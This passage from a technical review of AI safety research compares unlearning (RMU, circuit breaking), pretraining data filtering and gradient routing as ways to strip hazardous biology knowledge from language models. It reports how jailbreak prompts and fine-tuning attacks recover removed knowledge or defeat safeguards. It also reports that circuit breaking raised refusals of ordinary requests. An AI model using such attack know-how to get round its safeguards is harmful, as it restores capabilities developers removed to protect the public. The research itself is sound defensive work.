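Here x_F is a passage from the forget set, x_R is a passage from the retain set, and E is the average over passages. The activations of one chosen layer are h in the model being trained and h₀ in a frozen copy of the original. The remaining symbols are a random unit vector u, a target length c, and the weight α on the retain term.

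The developer draws u once, before training. At each step, the first term measures how far the activations on a forget passage are from the target c·u. The second term measures how far the activations on a retain passage have moved from those of the frozen copy. Training adjusts the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce both distances. Dang and colleagues ran 500 steps with four passages per batch, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

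An early version of Li and colleagues' method used a meaningful direction. They ran the model on "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and on the same sentence with "expert", then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Adding a multiple of the difference was supposed to give the model a novice's grasp of the subject. Later work adopted a random direction, which has no such meaning and makes the activations useless.

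The layers after the chosen one don't change, but they now receive nearly the same vector for every token of a virology text, whatever the question is. Dang and colleagues model this vector as c·u plus a little noise. If so, the differences between the final scores come mostly from the noise. They also found that the highest score was usually lower than in the original model, so the model was less confident in what it wrote.

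The method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, from 63.7% to 28.8% on WMDP's biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on its cybersecurity questions. Both results are close to chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

These results show that the model can no longer use the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions, but the knowledge may still be there. Li and colleagues looked for it by training a linear classifier to read the correct answers from the model's activations. At every layer of the models edited with the early version, the classifier did only slightly better than chance. A more complex classifier might do better. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression because it controls how the model behaves without aiming to erase traces of the knowledge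 from its parameters.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking also redirects activations, but its designers wanted to stop harmful replies in general, including those that clever prompts extract from a model trained to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compare the activations h with the original h₀ on the same harmful text and minimise

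L_forget = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). If the original activations were (3, 4), new activations of (4, −3) would bring the loss to zero, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The maximum in the formula keeps training from pushing the activations further, towards the exact opposite of the originals. Unlike RMU, the method needs no target length. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to the originals, and its weight grows during training while the first term's weight falls by half.

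A model with refusal training will refuse a harmful request, so the activations behind a harmful reply will not appear. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful replies alone. For Llama-3-8B, they also put examples of proper refusals in the retain set.

They then sent the models harmful requests, first plainly and then with nine kinds of attack. On average, Llama-3-8B complied with 38.1% of the requests before circuit breaking and 3.8% afterwards, while its scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. However, those tests did not measure refusals, which rose from 2.2% to 6.2% of requests in a sample of real user conversations.

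This is good evidence that the protection works against attacks through prompts. It is weaker evidence about whether the model still has hazardous knowledge, because the researchers measured whether the model complied with harmful requests and did not run a knowledge test such as WMDP. The protection worked best for kinds of harm that resembled the training examples.

### Why related knowledge suffers

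A language model doesn't store virology in one place and vaccine research in another. Both subjects depend on many of the same parameters, so an edit that targets one also affects the other. The size of the effect depends on the gradients. Let g_F be the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest, and g_R the same for the retain loss. A small step of size η along g_F changes the retain loss by approximately

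ΔL_retain ≈ η g_F · g_R

Suppose both gradients have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The retain loss rises 80% as fast as the forget loss. To keep the retain loss constant, the developer sets λ to 0.8, but the forget loss then rises at only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its former speed. If the cosine were 0.1, keeping the retain loss constant would slow the forget loss's rise by only 1%. When the two gradients point in the same direction, no small step can raise one loss without raising the other.

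The retain term therefore works well when the two domains are far apart, as Korean and English are, but less well when they are close. It also protects only what the retain set represents. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as their retain set. The edited model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but its scores fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, subjects that a developer would want to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such problems to RMU disturbing activations regardless of which features they represent.

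In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then ran gradient ascent, without a retain term, on Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget passages, 3.8 on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 on unrelated subjects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Accuracy therefore fell almost a third as much on unrelated subjects as on the forget passages, where the model still answered 52% of the questions correctly.

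In the same study, NPO and another gentle method did far less damage, but they raised perplexity on the forget passages by no more than 65%, so the comparison doesn't show that they achieve the same forgetting with less damage. Su and colleagues could also partly predict the damage before unlearning, which is more useful to a developer. A statistical model that used only features of the texts, such as how similar the forget set was to the test passages, explained about 70% of the variation in relative damage on a subject absent from the statistical model's training data.

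RMU confines the damage better, but it still affects text close to the target. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on text to forget, text from the same field to keep, and general Wikipedia text. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the hazardous text and by about 100 on the text from the same field, but left it unchanged on the general text, so a developer who checked only general text would miss the side effects.

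They also measured how much each parameter's influence on the loss had changed. RMU changed this influence by 7.1% for the hazardous text and 6.0% for the neighbouring text, a difference within the margin of error. Three of the 12 methods hardly changed it.

### Choosing the settings

A developer first has to decide whether to try to remove knowledge of a given field. Li and colleagues wrote WMDP questions about chemistry but did not try to unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the reduction in risk would justify the loss of general ability. A developer who goes ahead then has to choose the forget set, the retain set, the layers to edit, the strength of the edit and when to stop.

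The forget and retain sets must differ in the knowledge they contain and in little else. When Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to WMDP, they had trouble with the document collections published for the purpose, especially in biology. They suspected that the model could tell the collections apart by superficial features, and so meet the unlearning objective without losing the knowledge that the test measures. They had another model turn both collections into questions and answers in the same format, and added Wikitext to the retain set. Li and colleagues, however, had found that their own method worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. Using such different text kept the method's forget and retain terms from conflicting, but it also made the model worse at virology.

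RMU's layer and strength have to be chosen together. The strength, c, sets the target length for the activations. Dang and colleagues found that c = 6.5 worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B but largely failed in later layers, where the activations were already longer than 6.5 and training barely changed them. Raising c makes the model forget more but lowers its MMLU score. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length to a multiple of the original activations' length, which makes most layers usable. At layer 7, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for plain RMU, but it also reduced MMLU to 55.0%, compared with 56.8%. The right strength also varies between models. Lee and colleagues used c = 80 for Gemma-2-2B, about twelve times the value for Zephyr-7B.

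In their arithmetic experiment, where multiplication and division were the forget domain, the results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Method | Learning rate | Accuracy on retained operations | Accuracy on forgotten operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference | 0.000007 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| Gradient difference | 0.000008 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
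| Gradient difference | 0.00002 | 18.3% | 0% |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.00006 | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.00009 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.0003 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 0.000006 | 75.8% | 22.8% |
| RMU | 0.000008 | 61.5% | 6.8% |
| RMU | 0.00004 | 5.0% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues found that entropy maximisation beat RMU both at preserving what the model should retain (80% accuracy against 62%) and at removing what it should forget (1.3% against 6.8%). At its best setting, gradient difference did about as well as entropy maximisation, so a retain term can make gradient ascent workable. But gradient difference was much more sensitive to its settings. Raising the learning rate by one-seventh took the model from almost full multiplication ability to almost none, and a further increase destroyed its addition as well. Entropy maximisation degraded more gradually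 around its best setting.

The ranking looks different for hazardous knowledge. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Zephyr-7B, LLMU, a method built on gradient ascent, reduced accuracy on the biology questions only from 65.5% to 59.5%, yet MMLU fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. The early version of RMU lowered biology accuracy to 29.3% and kept MMLU at 57.0%. One plausible reason for the different ranking is that addition and multiplication share their representation of numbers, so a method that scrambles activations on one also scrambles them on the other, whereas most of MMLU has little to do with virology. The amount of tuning also differed, and neither experiment establishes a best method for every domain. Larger models do not necessarily lose less general ability. The early version of RMU lowered MMLU by 3.9 points on Yi-34B, compared with 1.5 points on Zephyr-7B.

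The stopping point matters most for methods that can collapse. On a test using the text of novels, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that a model's performance on the retain set fell to nearly zero after a certain number of gradient-ascent steps. Developers therefore test the model repeatedly during unlearning and keep the version that best balances forgetting and retention. They also try many settings, and published results usually come from the best of them.

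Such a search can only protect abilities that the tests cover. MMLU covers virology, but only as one of 57 subjects. If a model's virology score fell by 30 points and nothing else changed, its average across subjects would fall by about half a point, and a developer who chose settings by that average would hardly notice.

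## The case for filtering the data before training

If the developer removes hazardous documents from the corpus before pretraining, the model never learns their contents, and nobody has to separate them from related knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which would be of little use to a bomb-maker even if somebody removed all its refusals.

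Few researchers outside the large companies had tested this idea on hazardous knowledge, because a fair test requires pretraining several models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues ran such a test under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### Filtering 410 million documents

Their training data was 500 billion tokens of web text, in about 410 million documents, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with a high share of scientific papers. They wanted to remove biology close to weapons work and keep the rest. They had 24,453 papers that WMDP's designers had collected as a forget set as examples of what to remove, and 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep.

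The filter starts with a keyword search. To build the keyword list, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from about 15,000 of the forget-set papers, then checked that each term on its own suggested a biological threat. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the two collections were in forget-set papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "bioinformatics". Any document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus without further checks, as 91.58% of the web documents do. The search flags the other 8.42%, about 35 million documents.

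A classifier can then review the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs on ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter model used for sorting text, and trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert labels covered only scientific papers, but hazardous facts on the web could also appear in forms such as lecture transcripts or exams. The researchers therefore had one language model rewrite papers in such forms and another label a sample of flagged web pages. The classifier estimates the probability that each piece of a document is hazardous, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105. A threshold this low, about 1%, also removes harmless text, such as a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic.

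Building both stages and running them over the whole corpus took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the compute for training one model. Rewriting papers used about half of that. The share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same corpus, because the compute needed for filtering depends only on the amount of text. In practice, the operation count understates the expense. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours, compared with 15,600 for pretraining a model. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, filtering costs about $7,200 once per corpus, while a second pretraining run would cost about $40,000.

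The researchers trained a baseline model on the unfiltered corpus and other models on filtered versions, keeping the architecture and settings the same. The strong filter removes every document flagged by the keyword search, which is 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter treats web documents the same way but sends flagged midtraining documents to the classifier, which lowers the share of midtraining documents removed to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on a little of their data twice to reach the baseline's 550 billion tokens.

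### What the filtered models knew

A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all correctly answered the same 405 questions (32%) when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions, which left 868. They also made a completion version, in which the model sees only the question and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the four answers. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

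| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong (keywords only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier in midtraining) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the completion test, filtering lowered the model's score to chance. On multiple choice, the weak filter only halved the model's lead over chance, from 18 percentage points to 9. The remaining lead may come partly from clues in the options that the clean-up missed, and partly from facts that got past the filter or that follow from ordinary biology. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the lower scores. When the researchers trained the baseline and a filtered model on 99,000 more such questions, both gained about two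 points and the gap stayed the same.

General ability hardly suffered, although the filters removed almost a tenth of the documents. The weak filter appears to have improved it, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model per filter, so the gain could easily be chance variation between training runs. The small losses surprised them, and they came to think filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much.

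On these scores alone, filtering isn't clearly better than removal after training. The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without an extra form of adversarial training. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score further than filtering did, but filtering did slightly better on the completion test. Prompts with 16 worked examples recovered more from the filtered models, and prompts optimised by computer recovered more from the circuit-broken ones.

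### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The models differed most when O'Brien and colleagues attacked them by fine-tuning. They trained each model for two passes through the WMDP forget set, 305 million tokens in total, over about 10,000 steps. The test's designers had drawn their questions from these papers, so the simulated attacker had nearly ideal material. They attacked each model four times, adjusting all the parameters in two runs and a small added set in the other two.

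Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of this training, and the model's score returned to the baseline. The filtered models improved too, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model. None of the ten earlier studies used for comparison had tested more than 3,000 steps, and safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles that contained nothing hazardous. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. For open-weight models, this matters as much as the deliberate attack, because many people who download one will adapt it to their own data and could remove a safeguard without knowing it.

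O'Brien and colleagues expect that enough good data would overcome filtering. They call a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the baseline after an attack, and they describe 10,000 steps as "not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost on the order of $100, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more.

They put more weight on how hard the data is to get. Creating WMDP cost over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble a comparable collection of truly dangerous text. The comparison is loose, because the $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker would not need. The forget set consists of published papers. No one has measured how much fine-tuning data an attacker would need for real weapons knowledge, or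 how good that data would have to be.

Filtering also combines well with later safeguards, such as circuit breaking. Models with both protections resisted prompts containing worked examples better than models with only one. Circuit breaking also helped when somebody put hazardous text in the prompt, which a filtered model can still use.

### Teaching false biology

Teaching a model wrong facts might protect it better than only withholding the right ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP forget set in two ways. In one version, it swapped names, numbers and technical terms for plausible errors that a non-expert would not notice. In the other, it replaced the content with garbled school biology. The instructions for this second version included a sample that described anthrax, which is a bacterium, as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial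 virus". The researchers then mixed the false papers into the midtraining data of strongly filtered models.

The result was disappointing. Models with false knowledge relearned the real facts slightly more slowly during fine-tuning than models with filtering alone, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on other tests they more often scored higher. The researchers suspect that even nonsense about biology taught the models the vocabulary, which helped them guess. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs with synthetic documents, so a more careful design might work.

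### From documents to tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford measured how medical text was spread across their corpus of educational web pages. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Deleting the flagged pages would remove a lot of harmless text and still leave medical passages in many of the others.

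Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from short quotations in English pages. Some tokens in a text also influence a model more than others. *Bergson* (2026) describes fine-tuning the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP forget set, and estimating how much each token contributed to its biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, about 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%.

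Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves the text intact but drops the medical tokens from the training objective:

L = −Σ mₜ log q(wₜ | cₜ)

where mₜ is 0 if token wₜ is medical and 1 otherwise. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home", with "inserted the catheter" marked as medical. Training does nothing to make the model better at predicting those three words, but the model still reads them when it predicts "and went home". Token removal also replaces the three words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the text coherent but may let the model work out something about medical words from how other words depend on them. Removal prevents this at the price of holes in the text.

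Either method needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford got their first labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Claude models described each feature and sorted the descriptions, which yielded 600 reliable medical features. A token was labelled medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Rathi and Radford then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

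Running the autoencoder over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. This classifier processes text in both directions because the words before and after "virus" determine whether it is a medical or a computer security term.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered corpora. The knowledge to be removed included clinical medicine, virology and immunology, but not public health or psychology. They measured the loss on medical papers, on papers from biology, the closest field the models were meant to retain, and on papers from unrelated fields. At 521 million parameters, they varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering always gave a lower loss on biology than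 document filtering.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers converted loss into compute. If a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches a certain loss on medical papers, they use the trend among the unfiltered models to find C_b, the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is C_f / C_b. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

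These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The researchers trained each model on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means the large model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With a slowdown of 7,000, it did about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the trend to sizes smaller than any unfiltered model they trained.

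A moderate difference in loss also produces a very large ratio, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), for instance, where C is compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to one 19% higher. The 7,000-fold figure also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much fine-tuning.

Other tests confirm that the filtered models lost medical knowledge. They scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities held steady, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. The researchers also trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token removal reduced correctness by a factor of at least ten. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss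 masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend in models that learn protein sequences instead of human language. Filtering out viral proteins made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, without hurting their performance on other proteins.

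The results for fine-tuning are less dramatic. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the level of the unfiltered one. Token removal required 13 times as many as RMU, loss masking three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, found that document filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking. The two experiments do not directly conflict, because they used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, but they show that document filtering does not always give a tenfold advantage. Larger models also took less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining compute, with both filtering and RMU. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made recovery much slower by combining filtering with active suppression during pretraining.

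### Noisy labels

No classifier labels every token correctly. Rathi and Radford simulated less accurate ones by flipping their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once there were many. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text. Such an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical tokens and a smaller share of the others, and a sufficiently large model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. This worked in models of up to 521 million parameters. However, the aggressive filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything, so the developer needs more compute to reach the same general ability.

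The labels also don't have to be very detailed. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of its surrounding text, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse. In another test, a larger token classifier trained on a tiny model's labels became more accurate than its teacher, whereas a document classifier trained the same way became less accurate. This is encouraging for subjects where good labels are scarce, although medicine, the subject tested, has a more distinctive vocabulary than many of them.

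### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A developer who filters dangerous biology out of the training data would still want the model to decline questions about it instead of inventing answers, but a model that knows nothing about a subject might be unable to recognise such questions. Rathi and Radford tested for this problem by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then giving them new questions of both kinds.

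The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

The researchers think token removal works because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The drawback is that all of medicine looks equally unfamiliar to such a model. In a further test, small models trained with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch and discuss another. The success of token removal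 also may not carry over to toxic language, since toxic text mostly uses words that the model has seen in harmless settings.

### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed public statements in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic say they filter their training data for safety. None of these companies said precisely what it had removed, how it had found the material, how much there was, or how it had checked the effect of removing it.

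OpenAI's model card for the open-weight model it released in August 2025 is typical of how developers describe filtering. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the card states that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". That statement doesn't show whether the filter removed 0.01% of the corpus or 10%. Fortune also reports that OpenAI has hinted at similar filtering for the proprietary GPT-4o. Anthropic has published an experiment that used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A year later, disclosure had not improved much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) notes that model cards often omit how much data was filtered and how much compute the filtering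 used, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep their pretraining methods secret because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. Safety is another reason for some secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed, since a ready-made collection of hazardous text would help an attacker. That reason does not apply to the share of the corpus removed or the change in test scores, and they reported both.

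### The limits of the evidence

Filtering cannot help with a model that already exists, and a developer who discovers the problem partway through training has already lost much of the benefit. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through pretraining, the filtering was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. Knowledge is easier to restore than to remove. They argue that a developer could teach a filtered model the missing subject through further training and offer that version to trusted users, without a second full training run.

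Both studies also used small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' baseline model was weak even for its size, scoring 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%. Olmo 3's developers used up to ten times as much pretraining text, and a filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents would let through ten times as many from a corpus that large. Filtering worked better on larger models in every series tested so far, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous capability from the few samples the filter misses.

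A large model might work out hazardous facts from documents that any reasonable filter would keep. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question, along with whether filtering can separate capabilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems. In cybersecurity, the same page often covers both, and removing individual tokens would not separate them.

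## The case for preparing removal during training

Filtering and unlearning both leave the training procedure unchanged, so every document can still adjust every parameter. Several groups of researchers therefore see changing the procedure as a third option. A developer who expects to want a model without virology knowledge can design pretraining so that the knowledge collects in a part that is easy to delete, or so that the finished model is slow to learn it.

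If this worked perfectly, the developer could train on the whole corpus and still get a model with as little knowledge of virology as one trained on filtered data. Some of the methods would also let the developer keep a version that retains the knowledge for users who need it.

### Gradient routing

Training on a passage has a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change with each parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed leaving the forward pass as it is and blocking parts of the backward pass, depending on the passage. In its simplest form, passage i changes parameter θⱼ by

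Δθⱼ = −η mᵢⱼ ∂Lᵢ/∂θⱼ

where η is the step size, Lᵢ is the loss on the passage, and mᵢⱼ is a mask that the developer sets. If every mask is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose the developer sets the mask to 0 for all but a small group of parameters whenever the passage is about virology. Then only that group learns from virology passages, and setting it to zero after training deletes what it learned.

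Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters that wrote children's stories. The forget domain was stories with words such as "tree" or "woodland", which made up a fifth of the training data. They added extra neurons to some layers and routed selected tokens from the forest stories to those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and trained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

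When every forest story was labelled, filtering withstood later fine-tuning best. After the researchers adjusted for the general drop in quality, gradient routing did no better than RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering. However, it also made the model worse at all other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

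A test on a model with 700 million parameters used no document labels. The researchers chose 20 virology-related tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", and routed only those tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary educational text (by 1.94) than on papers from the WMDP forget set (by 1.69). After 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and a short attack using two of the WMDP papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on those papers and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This effect is modest, and the attack was very weak. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the loss calculation hardly changed the effect, so the neurons held more knowledge of virology than the model had learned from those tokens alone.

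### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing works even when the labels are incomplete. This is their reply to the objection that a developer who can label virology text well enough to route it could also filter it out. They attribute the result to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled passages first builds features useful for virology in the designated parameters. Those parameters stay active when the model trains on an unlabelled virology passage and help to predict it, which leaves the rest of the model little error to learn from.

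The size of the effect depends on the push that training gives to the correct token's score. This push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the shared parameters alone give the next word of an unlabelled virology paper a probability of 0.1, and the designated neurons raise it to 0.9. The push then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the shared parameters learn about a ninth as much from that word.

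In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model's activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed there. An older design called DEMix, which gives each domain its own module and runs only one module at a time, showed no absorption. The unlabelled forest stories ran through the module for ordinary stories, which had to learn them by itself.

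### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and tested it against labelling errors. In each layer of a 64-million-parameter model, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons for the forget domain. They also reserved one of the 32 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Training then depends on the label:

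| Training text | Active parameters | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Reserved ones only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as retain domain | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

The step in the last row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters, so deleting them does less harm. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) also computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked gradients at the activations, which distorts the gradients for earlier layers and still lets forget text change some shared parameters.

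The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be forgotten. The researchers hid the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses them. With 20% hidden, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Shilov and colleagues call this percentage leakage. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because each missed document trains the model in the normal way.

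Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers contrast this with data-poisoning research, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If that is also true of hazardous documents, a filter would have to become more accurate for each larger model, while SGTM could tolerate the same errors. But the fall in leakage was measured only in very small models.

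The method somewhat reduces general ability. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final loss on English was about the same as the loss a filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring which parameters a passage would change if no mask applied. The results only partly support the theory. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters, as predicted, but the shared parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. Since little Spanish survived deletion, the shared parameters cannot have learned much Spanish from those updates, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters more than their size.

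A second test used naturally occurring errors. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. The forget domain was the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labels as biology, which make up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

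| Subject of test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they used the saved compute to train on other articles. SGTM removed the most biology, and restoring it took as much fine-tuning as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after RMU. But compared with the weak filter, SGTM removed only slightly more biology and much more knowledge of neighbouring sciences. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the small amount of biology text that gets past a filter is dangerous. Shilov and colleagues think it could be, since frontier models can learn from very few examples.

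In principle, one SGTM run yields two models, one with biology knowledge before the deletion and one without it afterwards. In the main configuration, though, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%, because few parameters had been free to learn it. A version that let biology text change some of the shared parameters reduced the penalty to 30% but weakened the removal from 99% to 88%.

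### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

A developer who relies on filtering must train a separate model for every group of users with different restrictions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), designed to provide all of these versions from a single training run.

Each layer of a language model normally contains one large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for every sensitive domain. The output of the layer is

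h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core block, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core, which is always on, also includes all the parameters outside these blocks, such as the attention heads.

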